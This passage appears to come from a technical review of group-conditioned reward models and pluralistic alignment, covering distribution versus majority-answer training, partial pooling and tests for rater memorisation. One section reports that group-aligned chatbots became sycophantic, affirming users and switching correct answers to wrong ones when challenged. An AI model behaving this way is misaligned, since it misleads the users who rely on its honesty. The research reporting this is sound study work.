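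At the group level, GPO was a clear advance in 2023. Zhao and colleagues used two language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B-chat, and trained the module on some groups and tested it on others. With 15 or 20 context examples, its predictions scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method's on the 22 American groups and 8.4% higher on 14 countries. Training a separate reward model for each group on the same few examples worked less well than fine-tuning the language model for each group, possibly because the reward models overfitted. However, the American groups overlap. A woman with a degree belongs to both "women" and "college graduates", so many people in a test group had probably already contributed to a training group's averages.

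GPO also handled only multiple-choice questions, and at first nobody had used it to train a chatbot. *PluralLLM* (Srewa et al., 2025) adapted it to federated learning, in which each group trains a copy on its own answers and shares the weights instead. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) then used such modules as reward models. A server sends out candidate answers, each group's module estimates how likely the group is to choose them, and the system converts these probabilities into rewards. *APPA* combines the groups' rewards so that every group has some influence at each step. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned model, by contrast, needs only a group's name, not its answers.

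### The group's distribution or its most common answer

The choice of target can matter more than how the label enters the model. Suppose 55% of a group prefers the blunt answer and 45% the gentle one. A developer can train on this full distribution or keep only the most common answer. The average loss behaves very differently in the two cases as the blunt answer's score rises above the gentle answer's:

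| Score gap | Predicted share preferring blunt | Loss, full distribution | Loss, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.688 | 0.598 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.027 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.257 | 0.007 |

When the reward model trains on the group's full distribution of answers, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.2, which reproduces the real split. When it trains only on the most common answer, a bigger gap always lowers the loss, so by the time training stops, the model may well treat a narrow majority as unanimous.

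Reducing each group to its most common answer also distorts comparisons between groups. If 55% of older people and 45% of younger people prefer bluntness, the groups' most common answers are opposites, though the groups differ by only ten points. If the figures are 55% and 95%, the most common answers are the same despite a 40-point difference. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* trains on most common answers and leaves out questions where all the compared groups have the same one, so it would keep the first comparison and drop the second.

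Suh and colleagues compared training on the most common answers with training on answer distributions, using OpinionQA. Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.163 from respondents' answers after training on the most common answers, only slightly better than with a prompt alone, and 0.106 after training on distributions. Training on the most common answers closed about 10% of the gap between guessing all options equally and resampling the respondents, while training on distributions closed about half. Repeating each answer in proportion to its frequency worked almost as well as using the shares directly (0.107 with 100 copies), so a developer who has individual choices can train on all of them.

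A model can get better at naming the most common answer and still predict the distribution of answers poorly. Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, a method that combines models trained on different communities' texts. It named the wrong top answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for prompting, but its distance from the actual distribution was 0.285, much worse than giving every answer equal probability. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) likewise trains on each country's full distribution instead of its majority answer.

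Even a reward model that preserves the 55:45 split may produce a chatbot that doesn't. Developers usually train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, the ideal result of this training is

P(blunt) = σ( score gap / β )

The chatbot gives the blunt answer 55% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.1, and 98% with β = 0.05. Halpern and colleagues propose replacing the single reward model with several, so that the share of models favoring each answer matches the share of raters who favor it. For this group, 11 of 20 equally weighted models would score the blunt answer higher. Developers would then use each model to train a separate version of the chatbot.

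*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drift with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The researchers built artificial conversations from international survey questions, with preferred answers that followed each country's real distribution of opinion. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the small model Pythia-2.8B was 0.122 from American opinion after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.352 after DPO. Yao and colleagues attribute this to conflicting pairs, whose effects partly cancel out. The formula above may also explain the drift, because DPO aims at the same ideal result.

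Their alternative has the model choose an opinion first, such as "somewhat good job", and then write an answer that expresses it. Training matches the frequency of each opinion to the country's distribution, which reduced the distance to 0.068. But the method needs a separate model for each group, and data that state or imply the opinion behind each answer.

### When a group label names a person

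A developer needs enough raters from a group to preserve its distribution of answers. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains on the answers of people with each combination of background attributes, and describes those answers as samples from the true distribution. If only one person has a given combination and answers each question once, the sample shows no disagreement on any question.

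Combinations shrink quickly. DICES-350 has 104 raters, with five categories of race, two of gender and three of age. Suppose the developer also records four levels of education. The last column shows how many raters would have a cell to themselves if each rater were equally likely to fall into any cell:

| Attributes in the label | Cells | Raters per cell | Raters alone in their cell |
|---|---|---|---|
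| Race | 5 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Race and gender | 10 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Race, gender and age | 30 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Race, gender, age and education | 120 | 0.9 | 44 |

With all four attributes there are more cells than raters, so about 50 cells would be empty and another 44 would hold one person each. For those 44 people, the profile identifies a single rater. Each of them labelled 350 conversations, which gives a model plenty of opportunity to learn that person's habits and associate them with a description such as "Asian women over 40 with a degree".

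Raters aren't evenly spread across groups, so some cells become tiny sooner. Prabhakaran and colleagues list only two White millennials and two multiracial millennials in DICES-350, before any split by gender. They left combinations of race and age out of their analysis because some were too small to test.

Gains from longer profiles are hard to interpret. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of attributes help considerably in predicting raters' labels, whereas earlier work with single attributes found no benefit. The improvement could occur because attributes interact, as age and politics do in Measuring Hate Speech, or because a longer profile comes closer to identifying the individual rater.

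Going back to broad groups can hide differences within them. In DICES-350, White men agree with one another much more than White women do. A model with one label for all 25 White raters would not capture that difference, while a model with two labels would have data from only nine White men. A developer could keep the attributes separate and add up their effects, which requires ten adjustments instead of one for each of 120 cells but assumes the attributes don't interact.

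### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between giving a small group its own estimate and merging it with everyone else. It takes a weighted average:

estimate = w × (group's own average) + (1 − w) × (overall average)

w = t² / ( t² + (s² + e²/m)/n )

Here t is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages around the overall average. As in the earlier sample-size example, s is the spread of raters within a group, e is the variation in one rater's labels, m is the number of labels per rater, and n is the number of raters in the group. The more raters a group has, the more its own average counts. When groups differ a lot, t is large and the estimates shrink less.

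Take s = 0.5, e = 1 and 100 labels per rater, as before, and let t be 0.1. The weight then simplifies to n/(n + 26). If a group's raters score blunt answers 0.2 above the overall average, partial pooling gives these estimates:

| Raters in the group | Weight on their own average | Estimated difference from the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 26 | 50% | 0.10 |
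| 100 | 79% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 0.19 |

A single rater barely changes the estimate, while a group of 1,000 keeps almost all of its difference from the overall average. Multilevel regression applies this weighting automatically when it treats groups as random effects, and it estimates t from the data. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) uses a Bayesian version to study safety ratings from overlapping groups. Its raters include ten Indigenous people, whose own average would get a weight of 28% in the example.

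The overall average isn't always the best value to shrink towards. For the seven Black men in DICES-350, a developer could start with an estimate that adds the separate effects of race and gender, then adjust it using the men's own ratings. The model can then learn an interaction if the data support one, without having to estimate each combination of race and gender from its own ratings alone.

A neural reward model can do something similar. The developer trains one set of weights for everyone, gives each group a layer or adapter that corrects the shared model, and adds a loss penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Predictions for a group with little data then stay close to the shared model's.

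Either version has to count people rather than labels. If the formula treated one rater's 100 labels as coming from 100 people, that rater's average would get a weight of 44% instead of 4%, and the model would lose most of its protection against rater memorisation. In a neural model, the developer can average the loss over each rater's labels before summing across raters, so that raters who label more don't have more influence.

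Partial pooling can also hide a real difference. If a minority's true average is 0.2 above everyone else's and three of the company's raters belong to it, the estimated difference will typically be about 0.02, and the model will score answers for that minority almost exactly as it does for the majority. This estimate is statistically sensible, but the company may have added group labels to represent such minorities. With 26 raters the estimate would typically rise to 0.10, and with 100 to 0.16.

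## Testing whether the model has memorised its raters

A company that adds group labels to its reward model usually tests whether they help with a held-out-item split. It withholds the raters' choices on some texts during training, then checks whether the labels improve the model's predictions of those choices. The texts are new to the model but the raters are not, so a model that predicts better with the labels may have learned what older people like, for example, or only what the company's own older raters like.

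### What each explanation predicts

Four further tests can help tell group learning from rater memorisation:

| Test | If the model learned about groups | If it memorised raters |
|---|---|---|
| Label shuffling: reassign whole profiles among raters at random and retrain | The gain from the label disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Adding a rater ID: give the model a number for each rater as well | The label still helps, at least for raters with few labels | The label adds nothing to the ID |
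| Held-out-rater split: test on people who supplied no training data | The gain carries over | The gain disappears |
| Unique and common profiles: compare raters who share their profile with many others and raters who share it with nobody | Both kinds of rater gain | The gain falls mainly on raters with unique profiles |

A little arithmetic shows when these tests work. Suppose n training raters share each attribute profile, every rater supplies plenty of labels, and the model predicts the average of those n people. As in the partial pooling example, let t be the spread of the profiles' true averages and s the spread of raters within a profile. Compared with predicting the overall average for everyone, using the profile reduces the mean squared error by

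t² + s²/n  for raters in the training data
t² − s²/n  for new raters

The first term comes from real differences between groups, and the second comes from the particular people in the sample. The model learned an average that includes each of these people, so it fits them better than it should and fits anyone else worse by the same amount.

With s = 0.5 and t = 0.1, as before, real group differences make up about 4% of the variance between raters. The label would appear to explain these shares of it:

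| Training raters per profile | Real labels, familiar raters | Shuffled labels, familiar raters | Real labels, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | −92% |
| 3 | 36% | 33% | −28% |
| 25 | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| 100 | 5% | 1% | 3% |

A negative figure means the label makes predictions worse. Partial pooling would prevent that, but with three raters per profile the gain for new raters would still be only 0.4%. With three raters per profile, shuffled labels do almost as well as real ones, so nearly all of the gain on familiar raters is memorisation. With 100 raters per profile, shuffling removes most of the gain.

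Shuffling is useless when every profile is unique, because a shuffled profile identifies its rater as well as the real one. On raters seen in training, models trained on real and shuffled profiles would score the same even if the groups differed enormously.

The ID test can also miss a real group difference, because a group label adds little once the model has many labels from a rater. Suppose one rater's labels vary with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples. If the model has no labels from a person, knowing the group reduces the error variance for that person's average from 0.26 to 0.25. If it has 20 labels from that person, knowing the group reduces it from 0.0419 to 0.0417, an improvement about 37 times smaller. The group label helps more on kinds of text that the rater has hardly judged.

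The held-out-rater split is the most direct of the four tests, because a model can't have memorised raters who weren't in its training data. But a model can also fail this test for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

### The 2023 experiment on toxicity labels

Orlikowski and colleagues raised the question for text labelling in 2023, using the group-specific layers described in the previous section. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States, on comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They took a design from *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which has a layer for each rater but no group layers, and compared it with two extensions. The first added a layer for the rater's real group, and the second added a layer for a randomly assigned group, keeping the groups' relative sizes. The two extensions have the same number of weights, so only real group information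 could give the first an advantage.

They tested all three on comments that were not in the training data. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal importance:

| Group | Raters | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,116 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 2,450 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 65 or older | 119 | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
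| Did not finish high school | 25 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 60.2 |
| Non-binary | 23 | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

Orlikowski and colleagues report no significant gains from the real groups. Scores for people who didn't finish high school improved by nearly four points, but the standard deviation of that group's scores is almost five points. When they tested each of the 12 test sets separately, no group showed a significant difference on more than two of them after correction for multiple tests.

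Real and shuffled groups scored about the same, and the shuffled groups didn't beat the version without a group layer, so the result isn't a sign of memorisation. Every rater already had a personal layer, which left nothing for a group layer to memorise. The experiment does show that group information adds little once a model has about 22 labels from each person. By the arithmetic above, this would happen even if the groups differed.

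Orlikowski and colleagues also note that they modelled one attribute at a time, so they could have missed the effects of combinations. They add that the comments covered toxicity in general, and that group layers might help more with comments about the groups themselves.

A company whose reward model has group labels but no personal layers can't rely on this result. It would have to shuffle the labels in its own model.

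### Five tasks and a reward model's prediction head

In 2025, the same four researchers and two others ran the remaining tests in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets, with 2,614 raters and about 147,000 labels in all:

| Task | Texts | Raters | Labels per rater | Raters in the held-out-rater test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 48 | 53 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 50 | 53 |
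| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 50 | 102 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 350 | 25 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 41 | 297 |

The offensiveness and politeness labels come from POPQUORN and the safety labels from DICES-350. The model was Llama 3 8B, with a prediction head in place of its usual word output, as in a reward model. The head chose one of three or five rating levels instead of producing a single score.

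The researchers trained four versions of the model. The first received only the text, the second received the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, the third received the text and the rater's ID number, and the fourth received all of these. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds. On new texts rated by people in the training data, adding the demographic attributes improved the macro F1 score on all five tasks. Adding the ID improved it much more, and adding the attributes to the ID made no substantial difference.

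On new raters, every version did about as well as the one that received only the text. This was inevitable for the IDs, since the model had never seen the new raters' numbers. The attributes could have helped, because the training data contained plenty of other women, older people and graduates, but their benefit was negligible. (A smaller experiment with another model, Mistral 7B, gave the same pattern on familiar raters for intimacy and offensiveness.)

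The researchers suspected that the model was using combinations of attributes to identify individual raters. To test this, they compared raters whose profile was unique in the test set with raters who had one of the most common profiles. Adding attributes helped most for raters with unique profiles and gave no consistent or substantial gains for those with common ones.

All of this fits rater memorisation better than group learning. However, the comparison of profiles is less conclusive than it looks, because common profiles differ from rare ones in more than the number of people who share them. For offensiveness, the five most common profiles all belong to White people aged 50 to 69. A model that sees only the text learns the average rating of the pool. People like these make up much of the pool, so their average is likely to be close to the pool's. Adding their attributes would then improve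 the predictions only a little, even if the model had learned something true about groups.

*Beyond Demographics* suggests another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgements more. The held-out-rater split can't rule this out, because few training raters, if any, share a given rare profile. Shuffling whole profiles among raters could rule it out. If the model is only using profiles to identify raters, its predictions for a rater given someone else's unique profile should improve as much as before.

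The safety result has a separate problem because the experiment seems to have included the 19 people whom the dataset's creators had excluded. The paper describes 104 raters, the number left after quality checks, but its tables of training and test data list 123. If some of the excluded raters gave every conversation the same label, a model given rater IDs would find them very easy to predict.

### Studies in which demographics helped

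Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found that demographics predicted raters' labels better than IDs did. They used the dataset from which Orlikowski and colleagues had drawn their sample. It has 107,620 comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. Their model was RoBERTa, a much smaller language model than Llama 3, and they measured how far its predictions were from individual raters' labels on average:

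| What the model received | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and rater ID | 0.92 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

The survey asked about people's use of the internet and their views on toxic comments. The data contained no rater IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one rater, so the full set of answers identified a rater almost as precisely as an ID would. The training data contained about 90% of the comments, so it would have included about 18 labels from a typical rater in the test. Memorisation could therefore account for much of the best score, 0.69.

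IDs probably scored poorly because the model had trouble using them. Adding an ID to the demographics raised the error from 0.79 to 0.85, even though the model still had all the demographic information. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a language model can use a description in words better than an arbitrary number. Llama 3 was able to use ID numbers in *Beyond Demographics*, but it is about 65 times as large, and it had at most 1,481 raters to tell apart, with more labels from each.

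*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that knowing who the rater is helps predict ratings in this dataset. Its model learned a separate list of numbers for each rater instead of reading an ID as text. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, had an average error of 0.90. A model given the raters' groups had an error of 0.81, and one given both groups and IDs had an error of 0.61.

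This doesn't contradict the 2023 experiment, in which Orlikowski and colleagues compared a model using both groups and individual IDs with one using IDs alone. Gordon and colleagues compared a model using both with one using groups alone. They report no model with IDs but no groups, so their results can't show whether groups add anything to IDs. The improvement from 0.90 to 0.81 may not be entirely due to groups either, because the standard classifier was trained on averaged labels and the group model on individual ones.

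Some of this evidence is hard to explain as memorisation. Fleisig and colleagues also trained a model on only three facts about each rater: race, which social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. Its error was 0.79, the same as with full demographics. They report an average of 31 raters per category, which apparently means per combination of these answers. In groups of that size, memorisation should explain only about 3% of the variance between raters.

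But it isn't clear that demographics produced this gain. With race alone the error was 0.88, no better than with the text alone, and with only the question about toxic posts it was 0.87. With gender alone it rose to 1.0. An irrelevant fact shouldn't raise the error that much, so some of these differences may come from unstable training.

*Jury Learning* contains another sign of a real group difference. The standard classifier had an average error of 1.12 for the 1,774 Black raters and 0.87 for the White raters. Memorisation can't explain this gap, because the classifier had no information about raters. Either the Black raters' average rating differed from the pool's, or Black raters disagreed more among themselves.

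A more recent model relies more heavily on demographics. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that selects among several specialised parts using the text, the rater's identity and the rater's attributes. It predicted toxicity ratings better than five other models for every demographic category.

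Because this model also learns each rater's habits, its success doesn't show how much the attributes contribute. In four of the five datasets, 85% to 92% of raters appeared in both the training and test data. The datasets' counts also imply an average of only 1.2 to 6.8 raters per combination of attributes. Memorisation is a less convincing explanation of the model's clearest success, on toxicity, where the overlap was only 40%.

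Xu and colleagues also tested their model on raters who weren't in the training data. It did as well as or better than a text-only model, but they scored both models on how well they predicted each text's average rating. A model can predict that average well even if it can't predict which raters will be above or below it.

### Why attributes may fail on new raters

Suppose the company runs a held-out-rater test and finds that age labels don't help. Age may have nothing to do with the raters' preferences. But the company may instead have had too few raters to learn the connection, or it may have recorded the wrong attributes. These explanations call for different responses, and further experiments can help distinguish them:

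| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No group signal | A regression with rater intercepts (and, for choices, random slopes) gives a narrow interval around zero |
| Too few raters | The gain on new raters grows as the company adds training raters |
| Wrong attributes | Other facts about raters, such as their attitudes, improve predictions for new raters |

To check whether it has enough raters, the company could train versions of the model on 50, 100, 200 and 400 people, keeping the total number of ratings the same, and test each version on the same group of new raters. If the gain from the age label is still rising at 400, recruiting more raters would probably help. If the gain is zero at every size, age may be irrelevant, or its effect may be too small to detect even with 400 raters.

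Planting a difference in the data would show how small an effect the model can detect. In a copy of the data, the company could change some of the older raters' choices, in both the training and test sets, so that these raters preferred blunt answers ten percentage points more often. It would then retrain the model. If the model doesn't detect the planted preference, its failure to find a real one of that size is little evidence that none exists.

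The company should also check whether raters' choices are consistent enough to predict. It could give the model a few of each new rater's choices and see whether its predictions of that person's other choices improve. If they do, the raters have stable tastes that the age label misses. If they don't, the raters may be inconsistent, in which case no attribute would help. The large gains from rater IDs in *Beyond Demographics* suggest that raters differ in stable ways on its five tasks.

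None of the explanations can be ruled out for those tasks. Except for sentiment, each of them had between 86 and 354 training raters, too few to learn much about combinations of four attributes. Learning the effect of a single attribute such as gender takes fewer raters, and 90 men and 90 women would be enough to learn most of a gap like the 0.2 in the earlier example. But such a gap explains less than 1% of the variance in single labels, so learning it perfectly would hardly change the F1 score.

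The Sentiment dataset had 1,036 training raters, so a shortage of people is a less likely explanation. However, its ten most common profiles, which cover 44% of its raters, all belong to White people aged 50 or over. A model can't learn much about the difference between old and young people with so few young raters.

The test sets were also small, with 25 new raters for safety and 53 each for intimacy and offensiveness. The published confidence intervals cover variation between the 30 training runs, apparently on one fixed split, so they don't show how much the result depends on which raters ended up in the test set. The results are good evidence against large demographic effects on these tasks but weak evidence against small ones.

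Some evidence supports the idea that demographics are the wrong attributes. In the regressions described earlier, measures such as social dominance and concern for protecting the vulnerable predicted labels when demographics didn't, and in Fleisig and colleagues' single-feature tests, the question about toxic posts did slightly better than any demographic attribute. A later section covers descriptions of a person's values, which extend the same idea. But attitudes and values can identify individual raters just as demographics can, so they need the same held-out-rater test.

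### From ratings to choices between answers

The experiments above all predict ratings of single texts, but a reward model usually learns from choices between answers. Xu and Jurgens note that the two formats capture related but distinct judgements. A model with rater IDs can predict ratings better by learning which raters are harsh or lenient, but this doesn't help it predict pairwise choices, where harshness cancels out.

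Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, shows this with the chatbot ratings in PRISM. He adjusted a reward model's scores to each rater's baseline and use of the scale. This reduced the error in predicting raters' scores by 8.6% but left the accuracy on pairs unchanged. He also proves that such an adjustment can't change which answer ranks higher, provided it never reverses a rater's scale. Some of the large gains from IDs in rating tasks would therefore disappear for pairwise choices, as would any gain from attributes that is due to one group rating more harshly than another. A model could still memorise tastes, such as one rater's dislike of long answers.

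Raj also tested whether six rater attributes, including age, education and political orientation, could replace the individual adjustments. After correction for multiple tests, only gender was related to the adjustments, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in raters' baselines.

Reward models can also memorise raters without any labels. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model on 25 different subsets of the same data. The model received only the conversation and the answer, with no information about the rater. Each pair of answers was in the training data for 20 runs. For the other five, they removed it along with everything else from the same rater. They then measured how much more probability the model gave to the rater's choice when that pair had been in training.

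On the English part of Community Alignment, facts about the raters were among the strongest predictors of memorisation. This was mostly because of people with at most a secondary education, whose choices the model predicted much worse when they weren't in the training data. They didn't differ from other raters in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them came from a second wave of recruitment designed to reach less educated people. A company could easily mistake an effect of that recruitment for an effect of education.

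Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised this trait through the raters' prompts and preferences. The models may instead have memorised the individual raters. When one member of the group was held out, most of the others would normally have stayed in training, so a pattern shared by the whole group should have helped the models predict the held-out member's preferences.

In PRISM, facts about the raters predicted memorisation only modestly. One reason may be that PRISM has about 41 pairs per rater, compared with about 178 in the Community Alignment data, which gives a model less opportunity to learn anyone's habits. Which AI model had written each answer was a much stronger predictor.

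A company that tests its own reward model should therefore include a version without group labels and compare that version's accuracy on familiar and new raters. A large drop on new raters would show that the model recognises people from their conversations alone. The company can then test the versions with real and shuffled labels on the same new raters, using new prompts. In *Beyond Demographics*, the new raters mostly judged texts that other people had rated in the training data, so the test was easier than what a reward model must do in deployment.

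Even a useful gain could be hard to detect. Raj's reward model, which had no information about raters, correctly predicted 64% of 5,402 choices by 278 new PRISM raters. If group labels raised that to 65%, the model would get 54 more choices right, or about one for every five raters. A few raters could account for the whole improvement, so the company should calculate its margin of error by resampling raters rather than individual choices.

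## Testing whether what it learned holds for the group

Suppose the company's reward model passes the memorisation tests because age labels improve its predictions for new raters and shuffled labels don't. The model has then learned something that older raters share. But if the new raters came from the same platform as the original raters, older people elsewhere may not share it. The model may also predict the average older person correctly and be badly wrong about how much older people disagree. To claim that the model reflects people over 65, the company needs to show that its predictions match what people over 65 choose.

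### A fresh sample of the group

A random sample from outside the platform, suggested earlier for checking the source of raters, can also test the model. Suppose 100 people over 65 from such a sample all judge the same comparisons. For each comparison, the model predicts the share who will choose the blunt answer, and the sample supplies an actual share. The two will differ even if the model is perfect, because 100 people are only a sample. On average,

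(observed difference)² = (model's error)² + p(1 − p)/n

where p is the true share and n is the number of people in the fresh sample. With 100 people and an even split, chance alone produces a typical difference of five percentage points. If the typical difference is eight points, the model's own error is about √(64 − 25), or six points.

A second sample matters because group differences often fail to recur. When Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE raters in half, about half of the surviving effects did not recur.

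The company should also measure how the label's gain changes as it adds training raters. By the arithmetic in the previous section, the gain is t² + s²/n for familiar raters and t² − s²/n for new ones, where n is now the number of training raters per group. If the groups differ, both gains approach t² as n grows. In the usual example, they are still far apart at 25 raters per group, but at 400 they are 4.1% and 3.6% of the variance between raters. A rising gain on new raters doesn't by itself show that the groups differ, because the gain would also rise if they didn't, but from below zero towards zero.

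A company that can afford only one sample size can average the two gains. The s²/n terms cancel, which leaves an estimate of t². This works for a model that predicts each group's plain average, but not for one that uses partial pooling.

### The group's own answers against another group's

A model may agree well with a fresh sample of older people because it is good at predicting people in general. To find out, the company can give the model each label in turn and score it against both groups. These accuracies are invented:

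| Label given to the model | Older people's choices | Younger people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| "Over 65" | 62% | 60% |
| "Under 40" | 58% | 63% |

Within each column, the correct label beats the wrong one, by four points for older people and three for younger people. Comparing across a row would be misleading, because one group may be easier to predict than the other.

If the groups mostly agree, even a perfect model can't be much more accurate with the right group label than with the wrong one. If 60% of older people and 40% of younger people prefer the blunt answer, the model's best guess is correct 60% of the time under the right label and 40% under the wrong one. The company can limit the test to comparisons where the groups differ, but it should pick them using one set of people and score the model on another. Otherwise it will select comparisons where the groups differ only by chance.

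*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* reports a test of this kind for chatbots. It uses OpinionQA, the collection of Pew surveys, to align four language models with 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. Another AI system turned each survey question into a chat message and wrote replies arguing for each option. The researchers tried three methods: describing the user's group in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on replies arguing for the group's most common answer, and using DPO to train it to prefer those replies to the others. They held back 265 questions for testing.

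On questions where two groups had different most common answers, they counted how often a model picked its own group's answer and how often it picked the other group's:

| Method | Own group's answer | Other group's answer | Significant gaps, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 0.302 | 0.282 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.303 | 12 |
| DPO | 0.406 | 0.280 | 16 |

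(The last column covers four models and five attributes.)

After DPO, the models picked their own group's answer more often and the other group's slightly less often, so the improvement came from learning about the group. Fine-tuning raised both rates, which suggests a little of its gain came from choosing generally popular answers. Neither method came close to perfect rates of 1 for the model's own group and 0 for the other. By implication, the DPO models still picked neither group's favourite answer 31% of the time, down from 42% before training.

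The average also hides large differences between attributes. DPO's gap between the two rates was 0.268 for politics but only 0.072 for marital status. For middle-income and previously married people it was about 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who validated political labels would be wrong to assume that income labels worked equally well.

The models probably didn't get these results by memorising individual raters. They never saw any one person's set of answers, only the most common answer of a group, and a question counted only if more than 30 members of the group had answered it. But the researchers split the data by question, not by respondent, so many of the same people probably supplied both training and test answers. This test won't show whether Pew's low-income respondents differ from other people on low incomes.

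The paper suggests dividing the respondents into groups at random and training on those groups, a control the researchers didn't run. This would do for survey answers what label shuffling does for raters. It would also help separate the effect of the group from other properties of its data, such as how divided its members are.

The test also doesn't measure how views vary within a group, and the paper says, "We claim nothing about reproducing within-group spread." Men and women had different favourites on 450 of the 1,065 training questions, but some of these may be near-ties, because even a small gap can give two groups different favourites.

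### Unequal gains and side effects

DPO improved the match for all 13 groups, but by very different amounts. The figures below are averages over the four models, and show how often a model picked the group's most common answer on all the test questions:

| Group | Before | After DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
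| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |
| Married or living with a partner | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |

Within each pair, the researchers used the same questions and number of training examples. The differences in gain were statistically significant for these three pairs but not for any comparison by education or income. The gain may have been smaller for Republicans because the models started further from their views, or because their answers were less predictable. The researchers tested neither explanation, and they caution that an unequal gain isn't necessarily unfair. They also trained each model only once per group, so the margins of error don't include random variation between training runs.

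Aligning the models with a group also changed how they behaved on subjects the surveys hadn't covered. The researchers measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement. In one test, they showed the models 200 Reddit posts describing a conflict in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. After DPO, the models aligned with Democrats affirmed the poster more strongly than those aligned with Republicans did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

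In another test, the researchers replied to each factual answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The Democrat-aligned models changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 10% of questions and the Republican-aligned models on 13%. No survey had asked Democrats or Republicans how firmly a chatbot should stand by its answers.

Three of the seven measures of sycophancy differed between groups by more than chance would explain. The measures often moved in opposite directions, so averaging the changes could make a model look unchanged. Nine of the 52 DPO models had an average change close to zero even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

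Some changes had nothing to do with the group. Fine-tuning made the models' replies less hedged in all 52 combinations of model and group, by more than a point on the five-point scale, probably because the researchers had told the AI system writing the training replies not to hedge. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot on such replies under the label "over 65" would get a blunter chatbot, and could easily conclude that older people prefer bluntness when the bluntness came from the training replies.

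The company could check for such effects by testing its label on unrelated subjects. If a reward model trained on questions about illness also scores bluntly worded recipes higher when the label is "over 65", the company should ask people over 65 about recipes before concluding that they prefer blunt ones.

### Whether naming a group is enough

Training on a group's answers costs money, so developers may hope that giving an existing reward model a description of the group is enough. Elle (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Perspectives* with seven open reward models. Elle gave each model a survey question with one possible answer at a time, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared them with the real distribution of answers in each group.

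Without any group description, the models matched some groups better than others, and these tended to be the same groups from model to model. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. The match with people in general depended mostly on which model was used. On PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is perfect.

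A reward model can get a high figure on this scale without having learned anyone's opinions. If it gives every option nearly the same score, it produces a nearly even distribution, which is never very far from any group's.

Elle then added a group description to the OpinionQA questions in three ways: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question about the attribute with its answer. The effects were small, at 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, where 0.1 usually counts as small. Most models matched the group better without the description. Elle writes that almost none of the effects were statistically significant but also reports p-values below 0.001 for all three wordings. Whichever is right, adding the description didn't reliably move the scores towards the group's answers. Elle didn't test descriptions on PRISM, so this result covers survey questions, not ratings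 of chatbot answers.

This may be because a description, like a group label, matters only if it changes the gaps between the answers' scores, and training on choices without group labels does little to teach a model such changes. In a separate test with sentences about social groups, descriptions made two of five models more likely to favour stereotypes and one less likely. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may respond better.

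The prompt in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* also had a weak effect, raising the average match with a group's most common answer by about one point, compared with seven for DPO. But the prompt only included an instruction to keep in mind that the user belonged to the group. An instruction to answer as a member of the group might have had more effect.

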